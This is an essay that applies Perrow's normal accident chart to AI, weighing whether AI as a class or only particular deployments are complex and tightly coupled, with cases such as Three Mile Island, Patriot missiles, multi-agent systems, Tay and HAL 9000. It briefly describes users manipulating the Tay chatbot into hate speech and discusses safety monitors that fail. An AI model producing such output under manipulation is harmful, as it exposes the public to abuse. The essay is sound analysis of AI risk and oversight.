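# Where AI Applications Fall on Perrow's Chart of Complexity and Coupling

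## Perrow's chart: what its two axes measure and what he placed where

Normal accident theory is an explanation of why some technologies have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999), a study of nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams, mines and spacecraft. The book is best known for its chart of 23 kinds of technology and organisation. The horizontal axis runs from linear to complex interactions between parts, and the vertical axis runs from loose to tight coupling, which is roughly how little slack there is. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Engineers and researchers now use the chart to ask how dangerous particular uses of AI are, from trading programs to driverless cars, and their answers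 depend on what the two axes measure.

The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. An Ohio University course review of *Normal Accidents* describes four failures. First, pumps stopped in the secondary cooling loop, which carries heat away from the reactor's own loop, probably because about a cup of leaked water had set off a false control signal. Second, emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against valves that a maintenance crew had left closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have revealed this. Third, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. Fourth, the panel light for that valve indicated "closed" because it registered only that the signal to close had been sent. All this took thirteen seconds. Coolant poured out of the open valve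 for 140 minutes. Another gauge made the system appear too full, so the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the core melted. The release of radioactivity was small, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports negligible effects on health.

A presidential commission named the operators' actions as the major cause of the Three Mile Island accident, and the NRC still lists worker error as a cause, along with faulty equipment and design. Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the operators had to choose whether to cut the flow of water before anyone could know that cutting it was wrong. After the accident, the manufacturer told other plants to keep the water running. Within months that instruction proved dangerous at one of them and was mostly reversed, which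 is fairly good evidence for Perrow's view. Some people had seen the accident coming, though, which fits his account less well. Operators near Toledo, Ohio, had also cut the flow after the same kind of valve failed in 1977, and an engineer at another utility had described the sequence in a memo that reached the manufacturer eleven months before the accident. Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, among the roughly 2,000 reports that utilities sent the regulator every year.

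Perrow used the term system accident, or normal accident, for one in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, in a system whose structure makes such accidents inevitable, though rare. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in a sequence that engineers anticipated and can understand. His everyday example of a system accident is a missed appointment. The coffee pot cracks, and in the rush you lock your keys indoors. Your backups then fail together, because the spare key is with a friend, the neighbour's car won't start, and a bus strike has filled every taxi.

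The word "normal" refers to inevitability, not frequency. According to the Ohio review, American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that about a tenth of these described accidents rather than minor incidents, and that 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

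### The first axis: linear or complex interactions

Linear interactions are expected, because they follow the production sequence or are plainly visible. Complex interactions are unfamiliar or unplanned, and either invisible or not immediately understood. Perrow later condensed the signs of complexity into eight items in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*.

The first is proximity. Unrelated parts sit close together, like a bath above a fuse box, and one can damage the other. Perrow's example is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew, perhaps not realising that oil was burning, spread the fire with water hoses.

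The second item is common-mode connections, in which several parts depend on one, as when the lights, the freezer and the internet router share a single fuse. If that one part fails, all of them stop working, which is called a common-mode failure. Chemical plants build in such connections deliberately, because heating one stage with waste heat from another saves fuel. If the heat exchanger between them breaks, both stages are disrupted, and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together.

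Two related items are interconnected subsystems (the shower runs cold when the washing machine fills) and limited substitutions (a string quartet cannot replace its cellist at an hour's notice, whereas a removal firm can usually find another worker). A microphone held too near its loudspeaker creates a feedback loop. A bath with separate hot and cold taps has interacting controls, because turning either tap changes both the temperature and the flow.

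Information is indirect when people have to infer the state of the system from something else. The lit call button beside a lift shows that someone has pressed it, but not where the lift is. The valve light at Three Mile Island was the same kind of indicator. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor core either, so the operators inferred it from the level in another vessel. The last item is limited understanding. A baker can keep a sourdough starter going for years without knowing why it works, and Perrow thought the same was true of many industrial processes that transform materials rather than assemble them.

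These are all matters of degree. Most interactions are linear in every system, and the Ohio review suggests thinking of accident-prone systems as perhaps 90 percent linear and others as 99 percent. Complexity in this sense has little to do with how advanced a technology is, so sophisticated machinery or software does not by itself move a system to the right on the chart. Perrow counted the manufacture of F-16 fighter planes as linear and a university as complex.

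### The second axis: loose or tight coupling

Coupling concerns what happens after something goes wrong, particularly whether the failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow lists six items for this axis.

In a tightly coupled system, processing cannot wait, just as milk coming to the boil needs attention now. The steps must happen in a fixed order, as when builders lay foundations before walls. There is only one way to reach the goal, like the single ferry serving an island. Supplies, equipment and people have little slack, much as a traveller with forty minutes between flights has little time to spare. A loosely coupled system allows delays, changes in the order of steps, alternative methods and more slack.

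The remaining two entries, on buffers and substitutes, concern recovery, and Perrow gave them the most weight in practice. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. A household in a power cut finds candles, and a host short of chairs borrows some next door. In a tightly coupled system, designers must plan the buffer or substitute beforehand. If an airliner loses cabin pressure, passengers rely on the oxygen masks already installed, and if a pilot falls ill, the only useful substitute is the second pilot the airline put on board. Improvisation sometimes works in tightly coupled systems too. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for the job. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

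A fast process that people can stop, reroute or undo is more loosely coupled than a slow one that has only one path and cannot be reversed, so speed alone does not make coupling tight.

### What Perrow put in each cell

The two axes divide the chart into four cells. The entries below come from the published figure, which is the same in the book and the encyclopedia entry.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
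|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport, marine transport, airways, some continuous processing (drugs, bread) | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning, DNA (genetic engineering) |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, assembly-line production, trade schools, junior colleges, single-goal agencies (post office, motor vehicles) | Universities, research and development firms, multi-goal agencies (welfare), mining, military adventures |

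A dam is the clearest case of tight coupling without complexity. When part of it gives way, everyone understands what is happening but nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect each other in ways no one planned, but another lecturer can take a class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. An assembly line is neither complex nor tightly coupled. A fault in the middle has no mysterious effect at the far end, and Steven Kelman noted in *Beyond Body Counts*, his 1984 review of the book, that there is time to switch the line off. Perrow expected system accidents as a matter of course only in the upper right cell, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled.

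Perrow placed power grids on the linear side of his chart, with dams and railways. In his scheme, a cascade of small failures, such as a large blackout, is evidence of tight coupling but not by itself of complexity, which requires hidden or unplanned interactions.

A system's position within its cell also matters. Dams and nuclear plants are close to their corners, but airways and junior colleges are near enough to the middle that a small change of judgement would move them into a different cell. Perrow was inconsistent about some placements. In the opening sentence of his encyclopedia entry, he lists marine transport and the air transport system as complex and tightly coupled, but the figure on the next page puts marine transport and airways on the linear side. He also calls mining linear in that entry, while his book describes it as slightly more complex than linear, and the figure agrees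 with the book. He placed the systems by judgement rather than measurement, and critics have faulted the chart for this.

### Catastrophic potential and the three policies

A system's position on the chart shows how prone it is to one type of accident, the system accident. Perrow separately judged its catastrophic potential, meaning its capacity to kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. Dams are on the linear side of the chart, yet the disaster at the Vaiont dam in Italy killed 3,000 people. Universities may have frequent system accidents, but these don't kill anyone.

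Perrow also divided victims into operators, users such as passengers, bystanders, and future generations. He thought risks were harder to justify for each successive group, because the later groups have less say and get less in return. A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* quotes his thresholds and ranking. He counted more than 100 passenger deaths as a catastrophe. For bystanders and future generations, he ranked nuclear power, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering highest, with chemical plants and ships carrying toxic or explosive cargo some way below, since their victims would normally number in the hundreds.

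From this he drew three policies. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He would restrict genetic engineering and some marine transport, allowing fewer risks than their owners then ran. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, aircraft, air traffic control, mining and road traffic. He also considered the cost of alternatives. Perrow thought solar power or safe coal-fired plants could replace nuclear power, and he preferred the serious economic disruption of giving it up to the contamination of a populated region. Aviation has no comparable substitute. The Columbia reviewer found the economics superficial, and Perrow himself called his estimates impressionistic. The policies therefore depend on much more than the two axes, and someone could accept every placement on the chart and still disagree about what to shut down.

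Disasters since 1984 complicate the link between the dangerous quadrant and large death tolls. In the encyclopedia entry, Perrow reviewed the best-known ones, including the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, and the explosion at Chernobyl. He judged that none was truly a system accident, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He also cited a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal but lacked the other conditions, such as the wrong wind and a dense, unwarned population nearby. So most deaths in complex, tightly coupled systems have come from ordinary failures that better management could have prevented, and luck has kept the number of catastrophes down.

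His definition also grew stricter. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway, so he excluded the Fukushima meltdown of 2011, whose operator had ignored warnings about tsunamis. It is doubtful whether Three Mile Island passes this test, because by Perrow's own account the company had not tried very hard and had taken three auxiliary pumps out of service in breach of federal rules. His argument about that plant was always that even a diligent company would eventually have had such an accident.

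### Why better organisation is not enough

Perrow argues against relying on more discipline to run systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control because events move fast, the steps are fixed, only the top of the organisation sees the whole, and operators must follow the procedure at once. Complexity requires local control because the people next to the equipment are the ones who can work out what an unexpected combination of small faults means, and they need the freedom to depart from the manual.

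This causes no difficulty in three of the four cells. A dam or a railway can be run from the centre, a university can be run from its departments, and a post office can be run either way. A nuclear plant needs central and local control at once. Perrow described safety engineers in the chemical industry struggling with the same problem, and operators who overrode the automatic system to isolate parts of the plant and shut them down by hand. He found no way to combine the two kinds of control without a massive and inefficient redesign.

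Other researchers study high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with very few accidents, and attribute this record to training, learning from experience and a shared commitment to safety. Perrow thought the political scientist Scott Sagan had refuted these researchers with a history of near misses in the American nuclear arsenal. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper by safety engineers, calls Perrow's own conclusion unnecessarily pessimistic.

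### Positions change

Perrow believed that almost all the systems that began in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant had been redesigned to be more linear, more loosely coupled, or both. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when separation rules and narrow flight lanes became technically feasible, so that a problem with one aircraft no longer necessarily affected others nearby. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

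Designs of the same technology can also differ. The steam generators in the type of reactor at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other firms' designs, which left people much less time to think. After the accident, the manufacturer gave up a commercial advantage by changing the system so that the reactor shuts down whenever the turbine does.

A system can move in the other direction without any engineering decision. In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, hurrying to catch a high tide, took a short cut through the Scilly Islands at full speed. In Perrow's reading, the hurry brought hazards closer together and used up the slack, which pushed the voyage towards the complex, tightly coupled cell. Oil refineries have drifted the same way over decades. A study he cites found that the largest and most complex refineries in its sample were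 also the oldest, at about 70 years, and that no one working there could remember all the additions made over generations.

Perrow later added to his list of risky systems. In the encyclopedia entry, written after 2000, he names banking and financial systems, hospitals and medical equipment as complex and tightly coupled, and suggests global financial markets, missile defence in space and software failures as recent or emerging additions. He gave none of these a point on the chart and hardly argued for them, so they carry less weight than his original placements. He also later denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident. There is some outside support for including hospitals. In its 2019 summary of *Normal Accidents*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) judges that many health organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but that only hospitals are tightly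 coupled.

The year 2000 computer problem led Perrow to reconsider how tightly coupled the world is. Many computers risked misreading the date, and people feared that the errors would combine into a worldwide breakdown. Repairs beforehand prevented most of the failures, and those that did occur, in cash machines, card systems and power plants, did not spread. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had supposed. He now wrote that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. In 1981 he had similarly noticed that a disturbance inside one nuclear plant spreads within seconds, while a warning from one plant to the next can take months or never arrive. A system's place on the coupling axis therefore depends on the unit of analysis, such as a single reactor or the whole nuclear industry.

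## The view that AI as a class belongs in the dangerous corner

Some writers place AI as a whole, rather than a single system or industry, in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant of Perrow's chart, or say it is moving there. Matthijs Maas, then a legal researcher at the University of Copenhagen, made an early and forceful case for this view in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He wrote that emerging AI systems "meet all of the relevant criteria" for normal accidents, and that regulators should treat such accidents as inevitable. He concluded that many uses of AI may be "even more susceptible" to them than nuclear power or aviation. His argument does not depend on AI reaching human-level intelligence, because it concerns the narrow systems of the time, which recognised faces, transcribed speech or traded shares.

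### Maas's four arguments

Maas begins with opacity. People can see what goes into many machine-learning systems and what comes out, but not why one leads to the other. Simulated tests cannot cover every situation that will arise in use. When a system fails, its operators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a broken sensor, biased training data or an attacker's input. They may also fail to recognise a near miss. This last point is strong because other industries learn a lot from near misses. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow describes an American scheme for reporting aviation incidents that received more than 4,000 reports a year. A pilot knows when another aircraft has come too close, but someone running a neural network may have no comparable event to report.

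Maas also cites an estimate that software contains 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. This is weaker evidence, because Perrow assumed that every system has faulty parts and asked how the faults interact.

The second argument is that AI connected to large networks, or competing with other AI, can act faster than anyone can stop it. Maas suggested that its coupling may be tighter than a reactor's. But speed alone does not make coupling tight, and Maas does not show that people generally can't stop or undo what AI does. He has more support for a related claim, that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. Monitors and automatic cut-outs are extra parts that may fail unnoticed or react in ways nobody planned, and operators who trust them may take more risks. According to *Accidents, Normal*, one of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. But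 extra interacting parts make a system more complex rather than more tightly coupled.

Maas's third argument is that the people who build and run AI have goals besides safety. A developer facing a release deadline has a reason not to report a small anomaly. A company may keep an incident to itself because the details would reveal how its system works. His fourth argument is that competition makes all these problems worse. Rivals act on messy data at even higher speed, while opponents try to hack or fool their systems. At the extreme, Maas feared a "flash war", in which the automated systems of two armed forces escalate a conflict that neither side intended. He made exceptions for slower uses and for sectors where everyone involved wants safety, but thought neither exception applied on a battlefield.

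The arguments about goals and competition fit Perrow's theory imperfectly. Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that the purest kind of system accident happens without any pressure to produce, when nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Pressure causes more small failures, which then have more chances to interact, but it does this in every kind of system. It changes a system's place on the chart only if it also uses up slack or brings hazards closer together, as the captain's hurry did on the *Torrey Canyon*. Maas says that incentives aggravate a weakness that AI already has for technical reasons. If the technical arguments are wrong, the arguments about goals and competition cannot show that AI belongs in the dangerous corner.

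One of Maas's military examples also has a rival explanation. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. In Maas's account, the operators were supposed to check the system's requests, but they trusted the system and approved its requests out of habit. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software accidents, traces the problem to how the US Army and its contractor developed the Patriot. An army psychologist who tested an early version of the controls recalled that an insect landing on them could change the settings. The controls went into service anyway because so much money had already been spent on them.

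*Machine Failing* also describes an earlier Patriot failure, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991, when a timing error let through a missile that killed 28 soldiers. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a fix. The article accepts that the Patriot was complex and tightly coupled, but denies that the failure was a normal accident. So even if military AI belongs in the dangerous quadrant, many of its accidents may be preventable.

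### Bianchi and colleagues' chart

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), the natural language processing researchers Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy added two points for AI to a simplified version of Perrow's chart. "Current AI" is complex but not yet tightly coupled, in the same quadrant as universities. "Future AI Models" are complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. They concluded that a normal accident involving AI would eventually happen.

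As evidence of complexity, they cite the size of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a change in machine translation. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, such as labelling the parts of speech, replacing the words and adding the right endings. Engineers could check the result of each step and catch an error before it spread. A single neural network now does the whole job, without intermediate results that engineers can check.

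The number of parameters is poor evidence of complexity, because Perrow warned that a complex system need not have numerous components. The translation example is better evidence, but it supports both sides. One network has fewer separate parts to interact than the old chain of programs had, which makes the system more linear, but engineers have lost several places where they could see what it was doing.

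In their 2022 essay, Bianchi and colleagues called AI loosely coupled because few systems fed one model's output into another. They knew of exceptions, such as chatbots that already worked as a chain of models and training methods that used one model's output as the reward for another. The essay is not entirely consistent, since it elsewhere describes AI as already meeting Perrow's criteria. It also calls voice assistants tightly coupled because children had used Amazon's Alexa to order toys without their parents' knowledge.

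Bianchi and colleagues' main example of tighter coupling to come is a driverless car combined with a language model. A conference speaker had suggested the combination so that cars could explain their actions to people. Bianchi and colleagues argue that the language model would have to connect to the brakes, steering and accelerator to work as intended, which would turn two complex systems into one tightly coupled system. They suggest a confirmation screen to restore some slack. But a model that only reads the car's data and talks to the passengers cannot apply the brakes. Designers decide how tight the coupling is when they choose what to connect, so the example supports a warning about one kind of design more than a forecast about all future models.

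The part of the forecast about connecting models has come true. In August 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) described companies beginning to link software agents together. It predicted that errors would cascade from one agent to the next, possibly emptying someone's bank account, but reported no known failure of this kind in real use. A year later, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) listed the typical features of these systems. Agents pass each other free-form text and hand on tasks without anyone rechecking who authorised them. They often share one underlying model, and they work faster than people can review.

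Bianchi and colleagues define coupling as the extent to which components are interconnected and dependent on each other. Perrow, however, listed interconnected subsystems as a sign of complexity and used coupling to mean a lack of slack, so more connections do not automatically mean tighter coupling. Most changes since 2022 belong on his complexity list. For example, a shared underlying model is a common-mode connection, and when the record of a task is scattered across several agents, people have only indirect information about what happened. *EAIR* (2026), which studies teams of agents inside companies, looks for problems at the boundaries between agents and names normal accidents among the older ideas that anticipated its categories. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes the term "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon" for the boundary beyond which models that are reliable on their own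 become unstable together.

The evidence that AI systems have less slack is weaker. Agents do have less slack when they work faster than their human reviewers or accept instructions from each other without a check. How much this matters depends on whether someone can stop or reverse the agents' actions. Tight coupling is most likely to come from agents with permission to act on real accounts and machines.

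### Availability and incompleteness

Bianchi and colleagues also thought that two axes were too few for AI, and added two properties of their own.

Availability means that almost anyone can obtain the technology. Few organisations can build a reactor or a dam, but the code for many advanced models is online and some of them run on ordinary computers. A failure can therefore begin anywhere, and many more groups have to manage a risky technology well. This argument draws on Dietterich (2018), who argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Meeting that standard becomes less likely as the number of users grows.

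AI differs from nuclear power in the number of systems in use, but that number doesn't describe how any one system behaves. A thousand failing chatbots would cause one large accident, rather than many small ones, only if they shared a fault or were connected to each other. Perrow's axes already cover both possibilities.

Incompleteness means that AI works only up to a certain level of performance. A model that does well on one set of data may do badly on another, and attackers can trick it with specially designed inputs. Bianchi and colleagues cite Chan's workshop paper *Loss of Control* (2021) for the point that models can cause harm when real data differ from their training data. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 percent of the time.

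Unreliable parts make unlucky combinations of failures much more common, which could matter for normal accidents even though the structure of the system stays the same. Suppose a system has two independent safeguards. If each fails once in a thousand times, both fail together once in a million. If each works only 80 percent of the time, both fail together once in 25.

Better models would not remove the problem entirely. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a standard measure of how well a model tells two classes apart, draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Even a perfectly accurate model could therefore be part of an accident.

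### Does opacity count as interactive complexity?

Maas, like Bianchi and colleagues, infers that AI is complex in Perrow's sense from the fact that nobody can fully see how a neural network reaches its output. But in *Normal Accidents*, Perrow calls interactive complexity "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator". *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a short commentary on the book, similarly explains it as the complexity of the interfaces between parts. A part whose inner workings are a complete mystery can still have a simple connection to everything around it.

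A post office, which Perrow placed in the linear, loosely coupled cell, would not become a complex system if it used an opaque neural network to read handwritten postcodes. The network might sometimes take a 7 for a 1, and nobody could explain why it did so on one envelope and not on another. The letter would go to the wrong town, someone there would notice, and the post office would send it on. If the network stopped working, clerks could read the envelopes.

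Defenders of the class view can reasonably reply that an opaque network has two of the eight signs of complexity on Perrow's list, indirect information and limited understanding. Its operators have to infer what it is doing from its outputs, much as the crew at Three Mile Island had to infer the position of a valve from a light. Its designers know that training works but don't fully know why. Perrow thought small failures were particularly likely to spread in unexpected ways through industrial processes that people understand this poorly.

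The reply shows that opacity is relevant, but not that it is enough to put AI as a class in the dangerous corner. The other six signs, such as common-mode connections, feedback loops and interacting controls, depend mostly on where people install the network and what they attach to it. The post office has the two signs that come with opacity and hardly any of the others. Missing information is also much more dangerous in some places than in others. The valve light mattered because the crew had to decide within minutes what to do about the cooling water, whereas a postcode can wait. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, accordingly says that applying Perrow's account to a particular AI deployment requires describing the relevant interactions.

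Perrow's chart doesn't help us tell dangerous uses of AI from harmless ones if we treat the network itself as the system and its parameters as the parts. Billions of parameters interact in ways that nobody planned and nobody can easily follow, and the calculation runs in a fixed order with no pauses, so the network would count as both complex and tightly coupled. Every large network would then be in the dangerous quadrant, including the one that reads postcodes.

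Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity and asks which of five common features of networks is sufficient for each. The most defensible conclusion is that opacity moves a system somewhat towards the complex side of the chart. How far depends on what else is connected and how quickly people need to understand a fault.

### Whether an accident is only a matter of time

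To support their prediction, Bianchi and colleagues write that the Chernobyl disaster, two years after Perrow's book, happened very much as he had outlined. But Perrow did not count Chernobyl as a system accident, as the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes. Maas makes a similar slip when he lists the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which Perrow also excluded, among the disasters that the theory explains.

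The correction weakens the prediction because Chernobyl is the only catastrophe that Bianchi and colleagues offer as confirmation. Without it, they can still argue that complex, tightly coupled AI would eventually have system accidents, but they have no example of such an accident killing large numbers of people.

Most of their examples of AI going wrong also look like component failures. An automated system in India refused food rations to a person who then starved. A grading system in Britain treated some students unfairly. A translation program translated "Good morning" as "Attack them", and police arrested an innocent man. In each case a program produced a bad result and an institution acted on it. The harm could be severe, but better checks might well have prevented it. The children's toy orders come closer to a small system accident, because the voice assistant and the payment system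 both worked as designed and nobody had planned for a child to connect them.

If AI as a class did belong with nuclear plants, Perrow's policies would raise the question of whether to give it up. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that "Abandoning AI is not an option", because hopes for a better future usually involve better AI and the economy already depends too much on its development. Perrow would not have found these reasons sufficient, since he would have given up nuclear power despite the economic cost. Bianchi and colleagues did not work out how many people an AI accident could harm or what could replace the technology. They expected no fatal risks soon, partly because the systems of 2022 were specialised for single tasks, which is no longer true of the leading models.

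Maas recommended making AI less opaque or less tightly coupled, limiting its speed or autonomy outside the settings it was built for, using varied designs so that systems do not all fail together, and sharing incident reports. He did not propose abandoning AI, and he thought these measures were feasible because people can reconfigure AI more easily than a nuclear plant. But if designers can change where a use of AI falls on the chart, AI as a class has no fixed place on it.

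Society can also give up one use of a technology and keep another. Dietterich compares two police uses of face recognition. At 15 public events in South Wales, the software helped police find 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms. He could imagine police using this system safely if officers checked every alarm. He could not imagine the same for a camera worn by a single officer confronting someone who may be armed, because the officer would have no time to check. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable, a rule that could exclude the body camera but allow the system at public events.

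## The view that each use must be placed separately

A second view holds that AI has no position of its own on Perrow's chart, because its uses can differ as Dietterich's two police uses of face recognition do. On this view, only a particular use of AI, together with the people, equipment and institutions around it, can be complex or tightly coupled.

Maas's exception for slower uses of AI supports this view. Some courts use algorithms to help decide whom to imprison. Maas considered bias in these algorithms a real and pressing problem, but he thought they might be less prone to normal accidents because the speed of the decisions is "bottlenecked—for now" by human organisations. Some of the decisions can wait, so staff may have time to notice a wrong score or to look for statistical bias across many cases. Human approval is already part of how a court works, whereas requiring it for each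 action on a battlefield is a safety measure that slows the system down.

A judge with time to catch an error could still miss it by coming to accept risk scores out of habit, like the Patriot operators in Maas's account. The court also has more slack than the defendant, since an appeal can correct a sentence but can't give back the months already served. The qualification "for now" matters because if a court let the scores take effect automatically, the same algorithm would be part of a more tightly coupled system. Maas ended by calling for research into which sectors and applications are more prone to normal accidents, which makes sense only if they differ.

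### Systems rather than technologies

Perrow's placements mostly fit this view. He plotted aircraft and the airways they fly through in different cells. In *Accidents, Normal* he also described how American power companies adopted a reactor design from the nuclear navy. The navy's reactors were smaller and safer, and did not need to produce a huge, continuous output. To save money, the power companies scaled the design up to a size that Perrow considered unsafe.

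Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. The case shows that a subsystem's good record in one aircraft is weak evidence about another, but it does not isolate the effect of the surroundings, because the subsystem itself had also changed.

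Most entries on Perrow's chart are types of installation or organisation whose members resemble one another. Two dams, for example, hold back water in much the same way. Genetic engineering is an exception, because it is a technique with many uses, yet Perrow gave it a single point in the dangerous quadrant. A defender of the class view could ask for AI to be treated the same way. But a spam filter and a program that controls a chemical plant have little in common beyond their methods, so a single point for AI would misplace at least one of them.

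Considering an AI application's surroundings can also make everything seem complex. *The Missing Variable* (2025) classifies AI tools that support human operators as complex socio-technical systems because they combine people, technical components and organisational processes. By that standard, almost any workplace is complex, including a post office with a machine that reads postcodes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids this problem by treating a list of people, institutions and infrastructure as only a starting point and requiring an assessment to include the connections between them.

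### Williams and Yampolskiy's scoring scheme

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned this approach into a procedure. The analyst first decides where the AI ends and the surrounding system begins. They admit that this "requires some intuition" and recommend repeating parts of the analysis with different boundaries.

Next, the analyst lists the targets, the things the AI's output can affect. In a chemical plant these might include an electrical signal, a valve, the flow through the valve and the reaction downstream. The list should cover targets on very different scales, because a signal that looks harmless by itself may have serious effects further along.

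Four ratings then describe whether a person could step in before a malfunction became an accident:

- Time delay is roughly how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect (seconds, minutes, hours).
- Observability runs from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for an AI whose relevant workings are trivial to understand.
- Human attention is how much time people spend monitoring the AI, or how long they leave it between checks, when nothing seems wrong.
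- Correctability also runs from 0 to 5. It is high if people can switch the AI off without disruption, or if a backup can quickly take over.

For each target, the analyst estimates the worst possible damage by imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the AI. The analyst also rates the coupling and the interactions around the AI, and reads the risk of a system accident from this table:

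| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

On this scale a nuclear plant is in the worst cell, while a dam and a university both count as medium. A separate table estimates the likely damage from the amount of energy in the system and the "knowledge gap", which is how far the use of a technology has gone beyond people's understanding of it. The table gives a level of damage and the most distant group of victims it could reach, from operators to future generations.

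The ratings lead to recommendations. For example, if people can't easily correct the AI and can't take it offline, they should maintain a backup that doesn't use AI.

The accident table leaves out much of what Perrow meant by coupling. Like Bianchi and colleagues, Williams and Yampolskiy define coupling by the number and strength of the connections between components. Their ratings for time delay and correctability are much closer to Perrow's idea of slack, but these affect only the recommendations, not the cell. For any system with a medium risk or higher, they recommend reducing complexity and adding central control to move it towards the safest cell, which conflicts with their own account of the theory, where centralisation tightens coupling.

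### Tay and HAL 9000

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that chatted with the public on Twitter. Users manipulated it into producing hate speech, and the company took it offline permanently. Williams and Yampolskiy also applied their scheme to HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Their ratings were as follows:

| AI and target | Coupling | Interactions | Accident risk | Worst damage |
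|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay: writing tweets | High | Complex | Catastrophic | Loss of reputation |
| HAL: life support | High | Moderate | High | $10 billion and four lives |
| HAL: navigation | Low | Moderate | Low | $10 billion and four lives |
| HAL: conversation with the crew | Medium | Complex | High | $5 billion |

Tay shares the worst cell with nuclear plants, although the worst damage Williams and Yampolskiy could identify was to a company's reputation. "Catastrophic" is therefore a misleading name for the cell. HAL's navigation, by contrast, has a low risk of system accidents, but losing control of it could kill the whole crew. These cases support Perrow's decision to judge catastrophic potential separately.

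Tay's position is doubtful, though. Its tweets went out within seconds, and staff could not read them all. But Tay was a demonstration, so Microsoft could switch it off with no practical loss. By Williams and Yampolskiy's own definition, that should make Tay highly correctable, yet they scored its correctability 2 out of 5. In Perrow's terms, Tay had a good deal of slack, and it arguably belongs nearer to universities than to nuclear plants. The incident was not a clear example of a system accident either, because users provoked the hate speech on purpose.

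Williams and Yampolskiy thought Microsoft could have kept the hate speech from the public by having a person check each tweet before it went out. The same chatbot would then have been part of a slower system, with a different position on the chart.

HAL has three positions on the chart because the things it is applied to differ. In the life-support system, pressures in different chambers can suddenly affect one another. The ship's manoeuvres take a long time and follow plans made well in advance. Conversation is complex because human relationships are, and it can become tightly coupled when the crew is under pressure and trust breaks down.

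These are the positions of three systems that include HAL, rather than of HAL alone. Rating them separately leaves out the danger of having one computer run the whole ship. In Perrow's terms, HAL is a common-mode connection, because a single fault in it could disrupt life support and navigation at the same time. Williams and Yampolskiy recognise this danger when they criticise the decision to give HAL unrestricted control of the ship, but none of the three positions reflects it, so the ship as a whole needs a position too.

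The damage table gives some strange results for HAL. Life support ranks low in damage potential because it uses little energy, although its failure could kill everyone on board. Conversation with the crew counts as a possible threat to future generations because nobody had tested how living in close quarters with such a machine affects people.

### Where to draw the boundary

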